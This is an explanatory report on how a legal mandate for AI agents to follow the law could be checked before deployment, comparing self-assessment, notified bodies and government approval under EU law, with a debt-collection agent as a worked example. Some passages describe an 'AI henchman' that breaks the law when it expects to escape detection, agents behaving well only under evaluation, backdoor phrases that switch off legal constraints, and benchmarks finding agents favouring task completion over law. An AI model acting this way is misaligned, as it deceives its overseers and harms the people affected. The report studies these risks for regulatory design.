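# Conformity assessment for AI agents that must follow the law: self-assessment, notified bodies and government approval

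## What a legality mandate asks for and what conformity assessment can show

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements. Toys, lifts, pacemakers and gas boilers all go through some version of it before they reach the European market, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 extends it to certain AI systems. Some legal scholars now propose that AI agents should have to follow the law, a far broader requirement than product law usually contains. A legislature that took up the idea would need to decide whether the company that built an agent, an independent assessment body or a government authority should check it before deployment.

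### AI agents and law-following AI

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks by acting on other systems, with little human involvement. While a chatbot can tell its user which forms a building permit needs, an agent can also fill them in, submit them and pay the fee. This matters legally because people commit many crimes and civil wrongs through a computer, and an agent can take the same actions.

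Nobody has yet settled on a definition of "AI agent" fit for a statute. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the law review article that sets out the proposal most fully, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues have in mind a system that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as well as a human expert. They concede that this is too demanding for legislation, since an agent that could do only most of those tasks would raise the same problems. A loose definition would cover too many systems, since many existing ones are slightly agentic.

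A law-following AI is an agent that refuses illegal orders and also refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. It would decline to steal a competitor's price list, and if asked to find out what the competitor charges, it would try to do so without breaking into the competitor's server. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with an AI henchman, an agent that is loyal to its principal (the person or organisation it works for) and treats the law as one more factor to weigh. A competent henchman obeys the law where a violation would probably be discovered and get its principal in trouble, and breaks it where it expects to get away with it. The two kinds of agent would behave identically for long stretches, which makes it difficult to certify that an agent is law-following.

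Some evidence suggests that agents do not put the law first by default. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), a benchmark built on US copyright law, found that agents tended to put finishing the task ahead of legal constraints. The benchmark covers only one body of law, and carelessness would explain the result as well as a calculated choice to break the law for the user would. Either way, a developer who wants an agent to follow the law has to work to make it do so.

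### What the proposal would require

The proposal has two parts. The first would change the agent's legal status. Existing law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person, so strictly speaking there is no law for it to break. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) compare demanding that AI follow the law, as things stand, to demanding that cows follow it. They would make agents "legal actors", which bear duties without necessarily having any rights. The second part is the legality mandate itself, a legal duty to design AI agents so that they follow some defined set of laws.

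The first part has drawn much of the criticism. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some worried that talk of the agent's own duties would draw attention away from its developers. Others thought duties without any rights would be unworkable, because a fair finding that an agent broke the law might require giving it counsel and an appeal. A drafter can probably avoid this dispute with a statute that requires developers to build agents that refrain from anything that would be illegal if a human did it, because such a rule binds only the developer.

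The mandate would cover only some laws. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and fraud), and much less about jaywalking. They do not want perfect obedience, because the law is often unclear and an agent that refused every legally doubtful act would be of little use. They propose that agents have a general disposition to follow the law and apply it to whatever situation they meet. They prefer this to the older idea of translating a few rules into computer code, because current models can read statutes and cases in ordinary language.

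They identify four points in an agent's life at which the law could attach a duty to a human or a company, and sketch a sample rule for each:

- **Developing.** Anyone who develops an AI agent must take reasonable care that it is law-following.
- **Possessing.** Knowingly possessing an agent that is not law-following is a violation, subject to listed exceptions. Possession here would mean holding the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained system.
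- **Deploying.** Anyone who deploys an agent that is not law-following is strictly liable, that is, liable without proof of fault.
- **Using.** Anyone who knowingly uses such an agent is liable.

The word "deploy" has different meanings in this list and in EU law. O'Keefe and colleagues use it to mean, roughly, making an agent available for others to use. Under the AI Act, that is the role of the provider, the person or company that develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The Act's "deployer" is the person or organisation that uses the system in its own activities, so it matches the fourth item on the list, not the third. A mandate that combined the American sample rule with the AI Act's definitions would therefore put strict liability on the customer.

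### Why liability afterwards may not be enough

The law ordinarily responds to harm by holding someone liable afterward. O'Keefe and colleagues would keep and strengthen this approach. They suggest that courts could treat the use of an AI henchman as negligence in itself, legislatures could impose penalties even where nobody suffered a loss, and Congress could let people sue the federal government over the acts of its AI henchmen. But they give four reasons to doubt that these measures are enough when the stakes are high.

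A victim can sue only if someone notices the violation, which becomes harder as agents grow more capable and better at deception. The victim then has to prove that the agent caused the loss. The threat of damages hardly deters the company behind the agent if it has too little money to pay or has put its assets beyond the reach of courts. If the agent works for the state, immunity rules block many suits before they start.

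The weight of these reasons depends heavily on who runs the agent. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues report that some participants at the Cambridge workshop expected private companies to behave well enough under rules adapted from an employer's liability for its staff or from corporate liability. Sceptics pointed out that AI companies carry insurance, so damages will change their conduct only if insurers can price the risk accurately or reduce it. Insurance against cyberattacks, arguably the closest precedent, seems not to have made its customers much more secure. It is also unfair to put the full blame on a principal whose agent used criminal means to fulfil an innocent request.

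Participants largely agreed that liability will deter a government's AI agents less than it deters its human officials. An official who receives an unlawful order may be held back by conscience or the fear of prison or disgrace, but an agent that merely does what its principal intends has none of these restraints by default. If the threat of punishment cannot make an agent hesitate before following such an order, the agent has to be designed to do so, which is the argument for acting beforehand.

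### Evaluation before deployment, and for whom

For high-stakes settings, O'Keefe and colleagues propose evaluating agents before deployment. Someone would first have to develop a technical method for measuring whether an agent is sufficiently law-following. The law would then require every agent in those settings to undergo this evaluation, and would permit its deployment only if it reached a minimum score.

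O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want to start with government AI agents, especially those used in the state's most coercive domestic powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and incarceration. They suggest that Congress could make law-following design a condition of funding for agencies to buy and run AI agents. Before deploying its agents, an agency would have to prove that they follow the law, using a method that Congress specifies. The requirement need not cover every government agent, since one that designs leaflets for a national park doesn't pose the dangers that concern O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan.

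O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan say they have no strong opinion about private agents, and think that policing and civil suits can probably provide much of the enforcement needed. The longer article grants that the state has an obvious interest in seeing its most basic laws obeyed, but weighs this against the burden an approval regime would place on innovation and personal liberty, which a later section discusses. It also mentions that developers could have lighter duties, either to disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so, or to write down and assess the precautions they plan to take.

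Neither text settles who would run the evaluation. When the article discusses private developers, it describes a hypothetical regulator that they must satisfy. A few pages later, when it discusses computer chips that run only certified agents, the certificate comes from "some private or governmental certifying body". A statute would have to settle the question, though a scholarly article meant to start a discussion can reasonably leave it open. The choice is also odder for government agents than for private ones, because if a government authority approved them, one part of the state would be vouching for another.

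### No general mandate exists yet

As of December 2026, no legislature appears to have enacted a general legality mandate for AI agents. In May 2026, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues still described such a mandate as a policy proposal and a research field. The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to undergo conformity assessment against its own list of requirements. That list covers matters such as data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, but does not include a general requirement to obey the law.

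China has come closest to a legality mandate in its wording. In May 2026, three central government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration, issued guidelines on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) summarises them, and Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates them in full. One point calls for embedded rules and behavioural guardrails so that agents "operate lawfully and compliantly". Under another, the authorities decide which uses to permit in sensitive sectors and can impose filing, testing and recalls, while for entertainment and office work the guidelines rely largely on self-assessment and industry self-regulation. However, the guidelines are ministry policy. They set out what officials should develop and create no statutory duty that a provider could breach.

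American lawmakers have so far proposed narrower rules. The Stop Rogue AI Act would set national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents on government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it after a breach at the AI platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI, according to Sabin's *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (2026). A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers only hacking, and only after it has happened. It would make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

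Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two statutes that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. One sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations. The other requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out the audits it covers, which examine the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California is therefore building a profession of outside reviewers, but neither statute, as Xinhua describes it, requires anyone to make AI agents follow the law.

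No legality mandate is in force, so there is no record of how self-assessment, notified bodies or government approval performs under one. A comparison has to draw on regimes that check other properties, or that check lawful conduct in a single field such as road traffic. EU product law is the most developed of these regimes, and a toy is the easiest example to start with.

### How EU law checks an ordinary product

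A company that wants to sell a wooden train for two-year-olds in the EU must meet the essential requirements of the 2009 Toy Safety Directive, which a newer regulation will replace in 2030. Essential requirements state in general terms what results the law demands of a product, without saying how to reach them. For example, a toy must not endanger children who use it as intended or in some other foreseeable way. Toys for children under three, and any parts that come off them, must also be too large to swallow or inhale.

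The directive does not specify what size is too small. European standards bodies do so in a harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the European Commission's request to give detail to a law's requirements. The tester pulls and twists the train, then drops any part that comes loose into a cylinder about three centimetres across. A wheel that fits entirely inside is too small. The company may meet the essential requirement in another way, but if it follows the standard, the law presumes that the train complies on the points the standard covers.

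The company may then assess the train itself if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements and it has applied them. If no suitable standard exists, or the company has departed from it, an outside body must first examine a sample of the model. In both cases the company compiles technical documentation, the file that describes the product and the evidence that it meets the requirements, and keeps it for ten years. It then signs a declaration of conformity, by which it takes responsibility for the train's compliance, and puts the CE marking on the train. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement, though shoppers often read it as an official seal of approval. For most toys, no official has seen the product.

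Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check products already on the market and can order their correction, withdrawal or recall. They may take a toy train off a shop's shelf, repeat the cylinder test and ask for the file. The system can let so many manufacturers assess themselves partly because the authorities may check their work later, with a test that gives the same result whoever performs it.

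### Three routes

EU product law uses self-assessment and notified bodies for most goods, but it requires government approval for some products, such as cars and medicines.

| Route | Who decides that the product may go ahead | Who bears responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The provider, which checks its own system and signs the declaration | The provider alone |
| Review by a notified body | An independent organisation, which grants or refuses a certificate; the provider then signs the declaration | The provider for the product, the notified body for the quality of its review |
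| Government pre-approval | A public authority, which grants or refuses permission | The provider for the product, the authority for its decision, so far as the law lets anyone challenge it |

A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products under a given law. Many are private companies, and the manufacturer ordinarily chooses the body and pays its fee. A notified body can keep a product off the market by refusing a certificate, but granting one does not relieve the manufacturer of responsibility. The same is true of government approval. A carmaker with a valid approval is still responsible for a defective brake. The three routes therefore differ mainly in who can block a product before deployment, since responsibility afterwards stays largely with the manufacturer.

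Whichever route a product takes, the assessor reaches a conclusion about a particular design, on a particular date, from the available evidence. That is nearly enough for the toy train, because a wheel too large to fit in the laboratory's test cylinder will be the same size in the nursery, whether or not anyone is watching.

An agent offers no such guarantee. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone can be sure that an agent will be as law-abiding when left alone as it is under close observation, and how an evaluator could rule out a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that lets a user switch off the legal constraints. An agent willing to break the law has every reason to behave during an evaluation, when a violation is most likely to be detected. The available tests also differ greatly from the work that agents do. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) measures how prone agents are to break EU law when a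 user makes a harmless request, but its designers acknowledge that it does not yet capture multi-step interactions, and multi-step work is what makes a system an agent.

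## Turning "follows the law" into a requirement that can be checked

No assessor can certify that an agent obeys all law. An agent that works on the open internet can come under thousands of rules in dozens of countries, and courts settle what some of those rules mean only after someone has acted. A toy tester can check that a part is "too large to swallow" because a standards body has already defined that as not fitting inside a cylinder of a fixed width. Anyone who drafts a legality mandate has to define "follows the law" in a similarly testable way, and most of the choices involved leave some unlawful conduct outside the certificate.

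### A debt-collection agent as an example

Suppose a software company sells lenders an AI agent that collects overdue consumer loans. The agent reads the borrower's account, sends emails and text messages, makes phone calls, proposes a repayment plan and records what the borrower agrees to. The company is the provider and each lender is a deployer. The agent makes 200,000 contacts a month, counting every message and call.

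*Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a voice agent for collection calls in Thailand, where the law fixes much of the conversation. A collector who reaches someone other than the debtor may ask only where to find the debtor and may not mention the debt. Once the debtor is on the line, the collector must give its own name, the creditor's name and the amount owed.

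The closest EU rules are in Article 10 of Directive (EU) 2021/2167, which covers companies that buy bad loans from banks and the servicers that collect for them. They must act "in good faith, fairly and professionally", give borrowers no misleading, unclear or false information, protect their privacy, and avoid harassment, coercion and undue influence. Other duties in the article are much more specific. After a loan changes hands, the borrower must receive a written notice before anyone starts collecting. The notice must split the amount due into capital, interest, fees and other charges, and name the authority that takes complaints. Every later communication must include a contact point where the borrower can get information.

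A mandate requiring providers to build agents that comply with the directive would leave out much of the agent's work. The directive does not cover banks that collect their own loans, and many of the agent's customers would be banks. It also binds companies only through the national laws that member states pass to implement it. The drafter therefore has to copy the chosen duties into the mandate and apply them to the agent, whoever uses it.

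### Which laws, and in which countries

A drafter can require compliance with a whole category of law, such as criminal law, or with a list of particular provisions. The category covers more, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for it. To measure compliance with EU law, *EU-Agent-Bench* had to narrow it to six fields (data protection, scientific misconduct, copyright, competition, discrimination and consumer protection). It has ten requests in each field, reworded to make 600 in total, and compares the agent's actions with an answer key that cites the relevant provisions. An agent with a perfect score could still break any EU law outside those scenarios.

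The list must also specify which version of the law applies. If it refers to the law as it stood when the assessor issued the certificate, the agent may keep following rules that have since been repealed. If it refers to the law as amended, the agent can stop conforming even though its code hasn't changed.

Territory matters as much as subject because Article 10 leaves room for further national rules on communications with borrowers. A text message that is lawful in one member state may therefore be unlawful in another. Benchmarks usually avoid this problem by covering only one legal system. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026), for example, uses US copyright law. A mandate can also avoid the problem if the certificate names the countries it covers and the agent declines to contact borrowers anywhere else.

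### Judging a machine by rules written for people

Most legal duties address people, so the natural test is whether the agent's act would have been unlawful if a person had done it. This test works less well when the offence depends on what the person was thinking. Suppose the agent tells a borrower that bailiffs will arrive tomorrow, but no lender has sent any. If a human collector had said this, whether it was fraud would usually depend on whether the collector knew it was false.

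O'Keefe and colleagues describe several ways to handle this. A court could treat an agent as knowing whatever someone had entered into it. It could use the agent's written reasoning as evidence, although they caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. Or the law could drop the mental element for agents, so the only test would be whether the agent made the false statement when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm.

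The last option suits an assessor best, because it requires little more than the transcript and the account data. It is stricter than the law for humans, since some honest mistakes would count as breaches. That seems acceptable in a product requirement, where the aim is to stop false statements and nobody is imprisoned for the agent's error.

### Operating conditions and the tolerated rate of breach

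How often an agent breaks the law can depend on how the user words the task. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui and colleagues asked agents to pick pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations from a mix of free and copyrighted images. They worded each task in four ways and varied the working environment, such as how the folders were organised. A reminder to respect copyright reduced violations, while time pressure and a remark that licences did not matter increased them among open-weights models (those whose parameters anyone can download). An assessor who tested only the neutral wording would have learned little about how the agent behaves for an impatient user.

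For the debt-collection agent, the conditions include the languages and channels it uses, the instructions a lender may give it, and the people it will talk to, including distressed or abusive borrowers and sometimes a child who answers the phone. If lenders can freely rewrite the agent's instructions, a certificate based on the provider's own instructions is very weak evidence that the agent will follow the law in use.

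The drafter then has to say how many breaches are too many. A system whose output varies slightly each time cannot guarantee zero, and even advocates of law-following AI do not ask for it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues report from the Cambridge workshop that automatic compliance could also apply rules more aggressively than legislators ever expected, which is another reason to tolerate some breaches.

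An agent's compliance could be measured against human performance, but the result would depend on the test conditions. Hui and colleagues gave their tasks to people without legal training and found that agents and humans broke copyright law about equally often under the neutral wording. When both were told to respect intellectual property, the agents did substantially worse than the humans. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues report a proposal to treat an AI as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the combined average for humans and AIs doing the same thing. That standard would tighten as agents improved. This is attractive as policy but awkward for certification, because a provider could not know while designing its agent what figure it would have to reach.

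Any rate also needs a defined denominator. *EU-Agent-Bench* excluded trials in which the agent never took the action under study, which left only about 30% of trials in the worst category. It also scored a trial with five illegal actions the same as a trial with one. Researchers can defend both choices, but in a statute either could let an agent pass that would otherwise fail.

### When the law is unclear

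Sometimes an agent will be unable to tell whether an act is lawful. It could follow its own best reading of the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this might lead it to radically unorthodox conclusions. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. The prediction must exclude factors such as hidden evidence or a bribed judge, because an agent could correctly predict that these would win the case and still be acting illegally. Predicting court decisions also fails for rules that never come before a court, which is a bigger problem for AI agents that work for governments than for those that collect debts.

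A private agent has the simpler option of stopping to ask a human. An assessor can check this fairly easily by giving the agent doubtful cases and seeing whether it hands them over. The drawback is that an agent can avoid ever breaking the law by handing over every case. Lenders would not pay for such an agent, so a drafter can probably leave that problem to the market.

Testing how an agent handles ambiguous law is separate from counting its breaches of clear law, and a low number of breaches is weak evidence that the agent interprets ambiguous law well. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) sets out one line of research to measure how far AI systems comply with the law across fields and countries, and another to test whether they use legal methods to interpret ambiguous rules.

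### Two existing formulations

British law already defines lawful conduct by a machine. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test only if it can drive itself "safely and legally". It drives legally if it does so "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

Under section 44, a vehicle commits an infraction if, while its self-driving feature is engaged, it does anything that would be an offence if an individual were in control, or that would make someone liable to a penalty charge under road traffic law. The first part covers any offence, not only traffic offences, but the Act assumes that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind. This seems to exclude offences that require intent or knowledge and keep those such as speeding, which a driver commits whatever they were thinking. Civil wrongs that are not also offences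 fall outside the definition.

The other formulation comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code for companies that develop general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, which covers only the most advanced models, lists "lawlessness" among ten model propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way. It defines lawlessness as acting in either of two ways:

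- "without reasonable regard to legal duties that would be imposed on similarly situated persons"
- "without reasonable regard to the legally protected interests of affected persons"

The two texts share the idea of a hypothetical human and differ on almost everything else.

| Drafting choice | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | "Lawlessness" in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Which laws | All offences, plus penalty charges under road traffic law | Any legal duty or legally protected interest |
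| Where | Great Britain | Open |
| Judged how | As if an individual were in control, with no proof of state of mind | By the duties of "similarly situated persons" |
| Operating conditions | The locations and circumstances of the intended travel | Open |
| Tolerated rate | "Acceptably low", with no figure | "Reasonable regard", with no figure |
| Unclear law | Open | Open |

The British definition is based on what the vehicle does, while the Code's wording is closer to describing an attitude. A model that considers a rule carefully but misreads it has arguably shown reasonable regard for it, unlike one that complies by luck. The Code is therefore closer to the general disposition to respect the law that advocates of law-following AI want, but its wording is much harder to test. Its drafters did not write it as a pass-or-fail standard, and companies that sign the Code treat lawlessness as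 one possible source of large-scale risk when they decide which risks to examine.

The British text is the better model for an assessor, though it omits the most important number, the risk of infraction that counts as acceptably low. The government must publish principles for judging whether a vehicle drives safely, and these must aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". The Act requires no such principles for judging whether it drives "legally", so the minister who authorises vehicles decides the acceptable risk.

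A drafter writing rules for debt collection could not copy the definition unchanged, because it depends on offences. Whether harassing a borrower is a criminal offence varies between countries, and leaving a contact point out of a text message is unlikely to be one anywhere. The definition's structure is still worth borrowing if the drafter replaces "traffic infraction" with a list of duties.

### Bright-line rules and open standards

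Some duties on that list will be bright-line rules, such as a requirement that a message contain a contact point. Anyone can establish a breach of such a rule from the facts without weighing them. Other duties will be open standards, such as fairness or reasonableness, which require someone to judge the whole situation. Article 10 contains both kinds of duty.

Open standards may well be the larger share. In the Thai project, Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues put each lender's procedure into a machine-readable file. One representative file contained 35 constraints, of which software could check only eight. The agent received the other 27 as instructions in ordinary prose. After training, it passed 40 of 43 test scenarios, up from 15, but the evaluation did not cover whether it followed the prose instructions.

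Legislators sometimes turn an open standard into a numerical limit. As Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues note, US law presumes harassment when a debt collector places more than seven calls within seven days. Software can easily check this limit, but a collector who calls five times in a week and threatens the borrower each time is harassing the borrower without exceeding it. A numerical limit can be useful if the open standard still applies, but replacing the standard with the limit is dangerous.

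Another approach is to restrict what the agent can do. The Thai agent cannot compose its own sentences and instead picks from a catalogue approved by the lender, which had 57 entries in the representative deployment. A reviewer can therefore read everything the agent could say and remove anything threatening. This works very well against abusive language, but less well against pressure that builds up through timing and repetition, since even a polite reminder can become harassment if it is sent forty times.

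The rest needs human judgement, and people disagree. In *Everyone is unique* (2026), a study of AI negotiators in debt collection, five people scored the interaction quality of 200 dialogues. Their agreement was 0.566, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They were not judging legality, and a panel with good legal guidance might agree more often. Still, two competent assessors could easily reach different verdicts on whether the same agent exerts undue influence.

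Researchers often leave out open-ended legal standards. Hui and colleagues excluded situations in which the user could plausibly claim fair use, the flexible exception in US copyright law, so they could label every image as permitted or restricted. That was sensible for a benchmark, but a mandate that left out such standards would drop many of the duties that protect borrowers most.

Precise rules can also be wrong. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues used one specification both to train their agent and to generate its tests. When they audited the specification, they found 11 defects. Their tests could not detect three of these, because an agent that follows a faulty rule passes a test derived from that rule. Someone other than the specification's author should therefore compare it with the law.

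### The requirement for the debt-collection agent

With one countable rule and one open duty, the requirement might read as follows:

1. This requirement applies to any AI agent that contacts consumers living in the named member state about overdue loans. It applies whichever company uses the agent, and whether or not Directive (EU) 2021/2167 binds that company.
2. In every message and call to a borrower, the agent gives a contact point at the lender where the borrower can get information. Each contact without one is a breach.
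3. The agent does not harass, coerce or unduly influence a borrower. Assessors judge its conduct as if a human collector with the same information had used the same words at the same times. They need no proof of intent.
4. Both duties apply to emails, text messages and phone calls, under any instructions that the technical documentation allows lenders to give, and with borrowers who are distressed, abusive or unresponsive.
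5. The agent meets the contact-point rule if it breaches it in no more than one contact in 10,000. To assess harassment, coercion and undue influence, three trained reviewers each read the full contact histories of the same 600 randomly chosen borrowers. The agent fails if at least two reviewers find a breach in the same history.
6. If the agent cannot tell whether a contact would be a breach, it does not make the contact and passes the case to a named employee of the lender.
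7. Every breach remains unlawful, and the borrower keeps every legal claim, even if the agent meets this requirement.

The figures are illustrative, and a legislature might prefer to leave them to a technical standard. A full mandate would also need clauses on privacy, false statements and the other duties in Article 10. Without them, an agent could tell a borrower's neighbours about the debt and still pass the assessment.

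The reviewers read whole histories because harassment often consists of many contacts that would each be harmless alone. Their finding is much less precise than a count. If they find no breach in 600 histories, an assessor can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one history in 200 contains a breach the reviewers would recognise.

### What one breach in 10,000 means

At 200,000 contacts a month, an agent that only just meets a tolerated rate of one breach in 10,000 contacts would still be expected to commit 20 breaches a month (200,000 ÷ 10,000), or 240 a year.

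The monthly total will vary by chance. If breaches occur independently, an agent with a true rate of one in 10,000 will commit between 12 and 29 breaches in about 19 months out of 20. A market surveillance authority that counted 25 in one month could not conclude that the agent had failed, but 40 would be hard to attribute to chance.

Checking the rate before deployment takes a large test. If an agent breaches the rule in one contact in 10,000, the chance that it gets through *n* contacts without a breach is 0.9999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 contacts. A tester therefore needs roughly 30,000 realistic contacts without a breach to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. Software can search that many transcripts for a contact point in minutes, but it would be much less useful for detecting harassment, even if another AI model did the judging. If that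 model wrongly flagged 1% of lawful contacts, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms a month.

These calculations assume that breaches are independent, but a single software fault often causes many breaches. If someone deletes the contact point from the agent's message template, every message is a breach until someone notices. One day of this would produce nearly 7,000 breaches, more than 27 years' allowance. A careful drafter would also limit clusters of breaches, for instance by requiring the agent to stop after a set number in a row.

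A lender also should not be able to treat the 20 breaches a month as permitted. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a vehicle can gain authorisation with an acceptably low risk of infractions, but the minister can still fine the company responsible or suspend the authorisation over a single infraction. Clause 7 gives borrowers part of the same protection. Without it, a lender could answer a complaint about a missing contact point by arguing that the law had already allowed for the breach.

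## Finding the route that EU law assigns to an agent

Under the EU AI Act, the field an agent works in largely determines who must check it before deployment. An agent that ranks job applicants needs a conformity assessment, which its provider carries out alone, while one that collects overdue loans usually needs no assessment. To find an agent's route, the provider works out whether the product is an AI system or only a model, whether the Act treats its intended use as high-risk, and which procedure Article 43 prescribes for that use.

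### Is it a system or a model?

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots, separately from AI systems, the finished products that people use. Only a system can be high-risk, so a company that supplies only a model does not go through conformity assessment.

An agent is normally an AI system under the EU AI Act. Nannini, Smith and colleagues find in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that an agent meets every part of the Act's definition, because it works with some autonomy, infers from its input what to do and influences its surroundings. When an agent runs on another company's model, as many do, the model's provider has the duties for general-purpose models, and the agent's provider has the duties for AI systems, including any conformity assessment.

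The Act does not define "agent". On its FAQ page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission considers the existing definitions of systems and models enough to cover agents. It calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary", and still did so after lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules in 2026. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has invited bids for technical work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

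### Is the use high-risk?

Article 6 gives two ways for a system to become high-risk, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain. The first, through product law, applies when the system is a product covered by one of the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Medical devices are the typical case.

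The other way is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment
5. essential private and public services
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. justice and democratic processes

Annex III covers only the specific uses it names within each of these areas. Under essential services, for example, it includes evaluating a person's creditworthiness but not collecting a debt.

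Classification depends on the agent's intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A provider could therefore try to avoid the rules by describing the agent as more harmless than it is. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission tries to prevent several versions of this. Human approval of each decision does not change the classification, so an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter approves every ranking. The provider must also classify an agent split into modules as a single system, for example when one module reads CVs, another scores them and a third books interviews. The Commission expressly extends this to agents that coordinate through linked actions.

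The guidelines also cover agents that are sold for almost any purpose. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because a user could apply them to anything. On the European Commission's reading, the classification depends on how the provider presents the tool. If the provider advertises it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. If the advertising shows the agent sorting job applications, a sentence in the terms of service is not enough to exclude that use. This could bring a large share of general-purpose agents into the high-risk category, since they are sold as able to do most office work.

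Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use from high-risk classification if it only performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment, improves work that a human has already finished, or looks for patterns in past decisions. A system that profiles people is never exempt. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, documents that decision and registers the system in an EU database. An agent that carries out a whole task will rarely qualify, and one that ranks people using their personal data is almost certainly profiling them.

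A customer can also become the provider. If an employer buys an office agent whose maker has properly excluded recruitment, and uses it to rank applicants, the employer has changed the intended purpose and takes over the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. Once the high-risk rules apply, the original maker will normally have to help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system. In that case, the employer could have to assess the agent without any right to see its technical file.

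### What Article 43 prescribes

Article 43 assigns a procedure to each kind of high-risk system. The original text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, still applies to the uses listed in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced the paragraph on regulated products.

Points 2 to 8 of Annex III cover every area on the list except biometrics. For systems in these areas, the provider follows internal control, the Act's name for self-assessment, which does not involve a notified body. The provider can hire an outside reviewer, but the review would not replace its own assessment.

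Self-assessment covers some of the most coercive things a state does. Police software that helps judge whether evidence is reliable, or whether someone is likely to reoffend, goes through the same kind of self-assessment as software that marks exams. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would start a legality mandate with government agents like these, but here the AI Act mostly relies on the provider's own assessment. If a police force builds such an agent for its own use, the force is the provider and assesses its own agent.

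Biometric systems, in point 1, have stricter rules. They include remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces), biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. The provider may choose between self-assessment and a notified body only if it has applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself. It must use a notified body in any of these cases:

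- No harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available.
- The provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it.
- Common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them.
- The Commission has published a harmonised standard with a restriction. The notified body then reviews only the restricted part.

The provider can normally choose any notified body. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For EU institutions, this is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

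This rule applies only within the procedure for outside review, and among the Annex III uses only biometric systems go through that procedure. An agent that helps officials examine asylum applications without using biometrics is therefore self-assessed. The provider of a police face-recognition agent can also choose self-assessment if it has applied the relevant standards in full, and then no public authority has to see the system before the police use it.

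Regulated products follow the procedure in their own product law. A medical device goes through the medical device procedure, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements and the provider's quality management system. Some product laws, such as the toy rules, let a manufacturer avoid outside review by applying harmonised standards. The manufacturer keeps this option for a product that contains high-risk AI only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements. If a product also has a use listed in Annex III, the product law's procedure takes priority.

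Cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery are listed in a separate part of Annex I, so the AI Act's requirements do not apply to them directly. Lawmakers intend to add equivalent requirements to the laws for those products, and the Commission must do this for machinery in time for August 2028. The machinery rules will therefore set the route for an agent that controls a factory robot.

The Commission can change the route for points 2 to 8 without a new act of Parliament and Council. Article 43(6) lets it require full or partial outside review for some or all of these uses by delegated act, a legal measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. The Commission must consider how effective self-assessment has been and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The effectiveness of self-assessment will be hard to judge for some years, because no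 provider has yet had to use the procedure.

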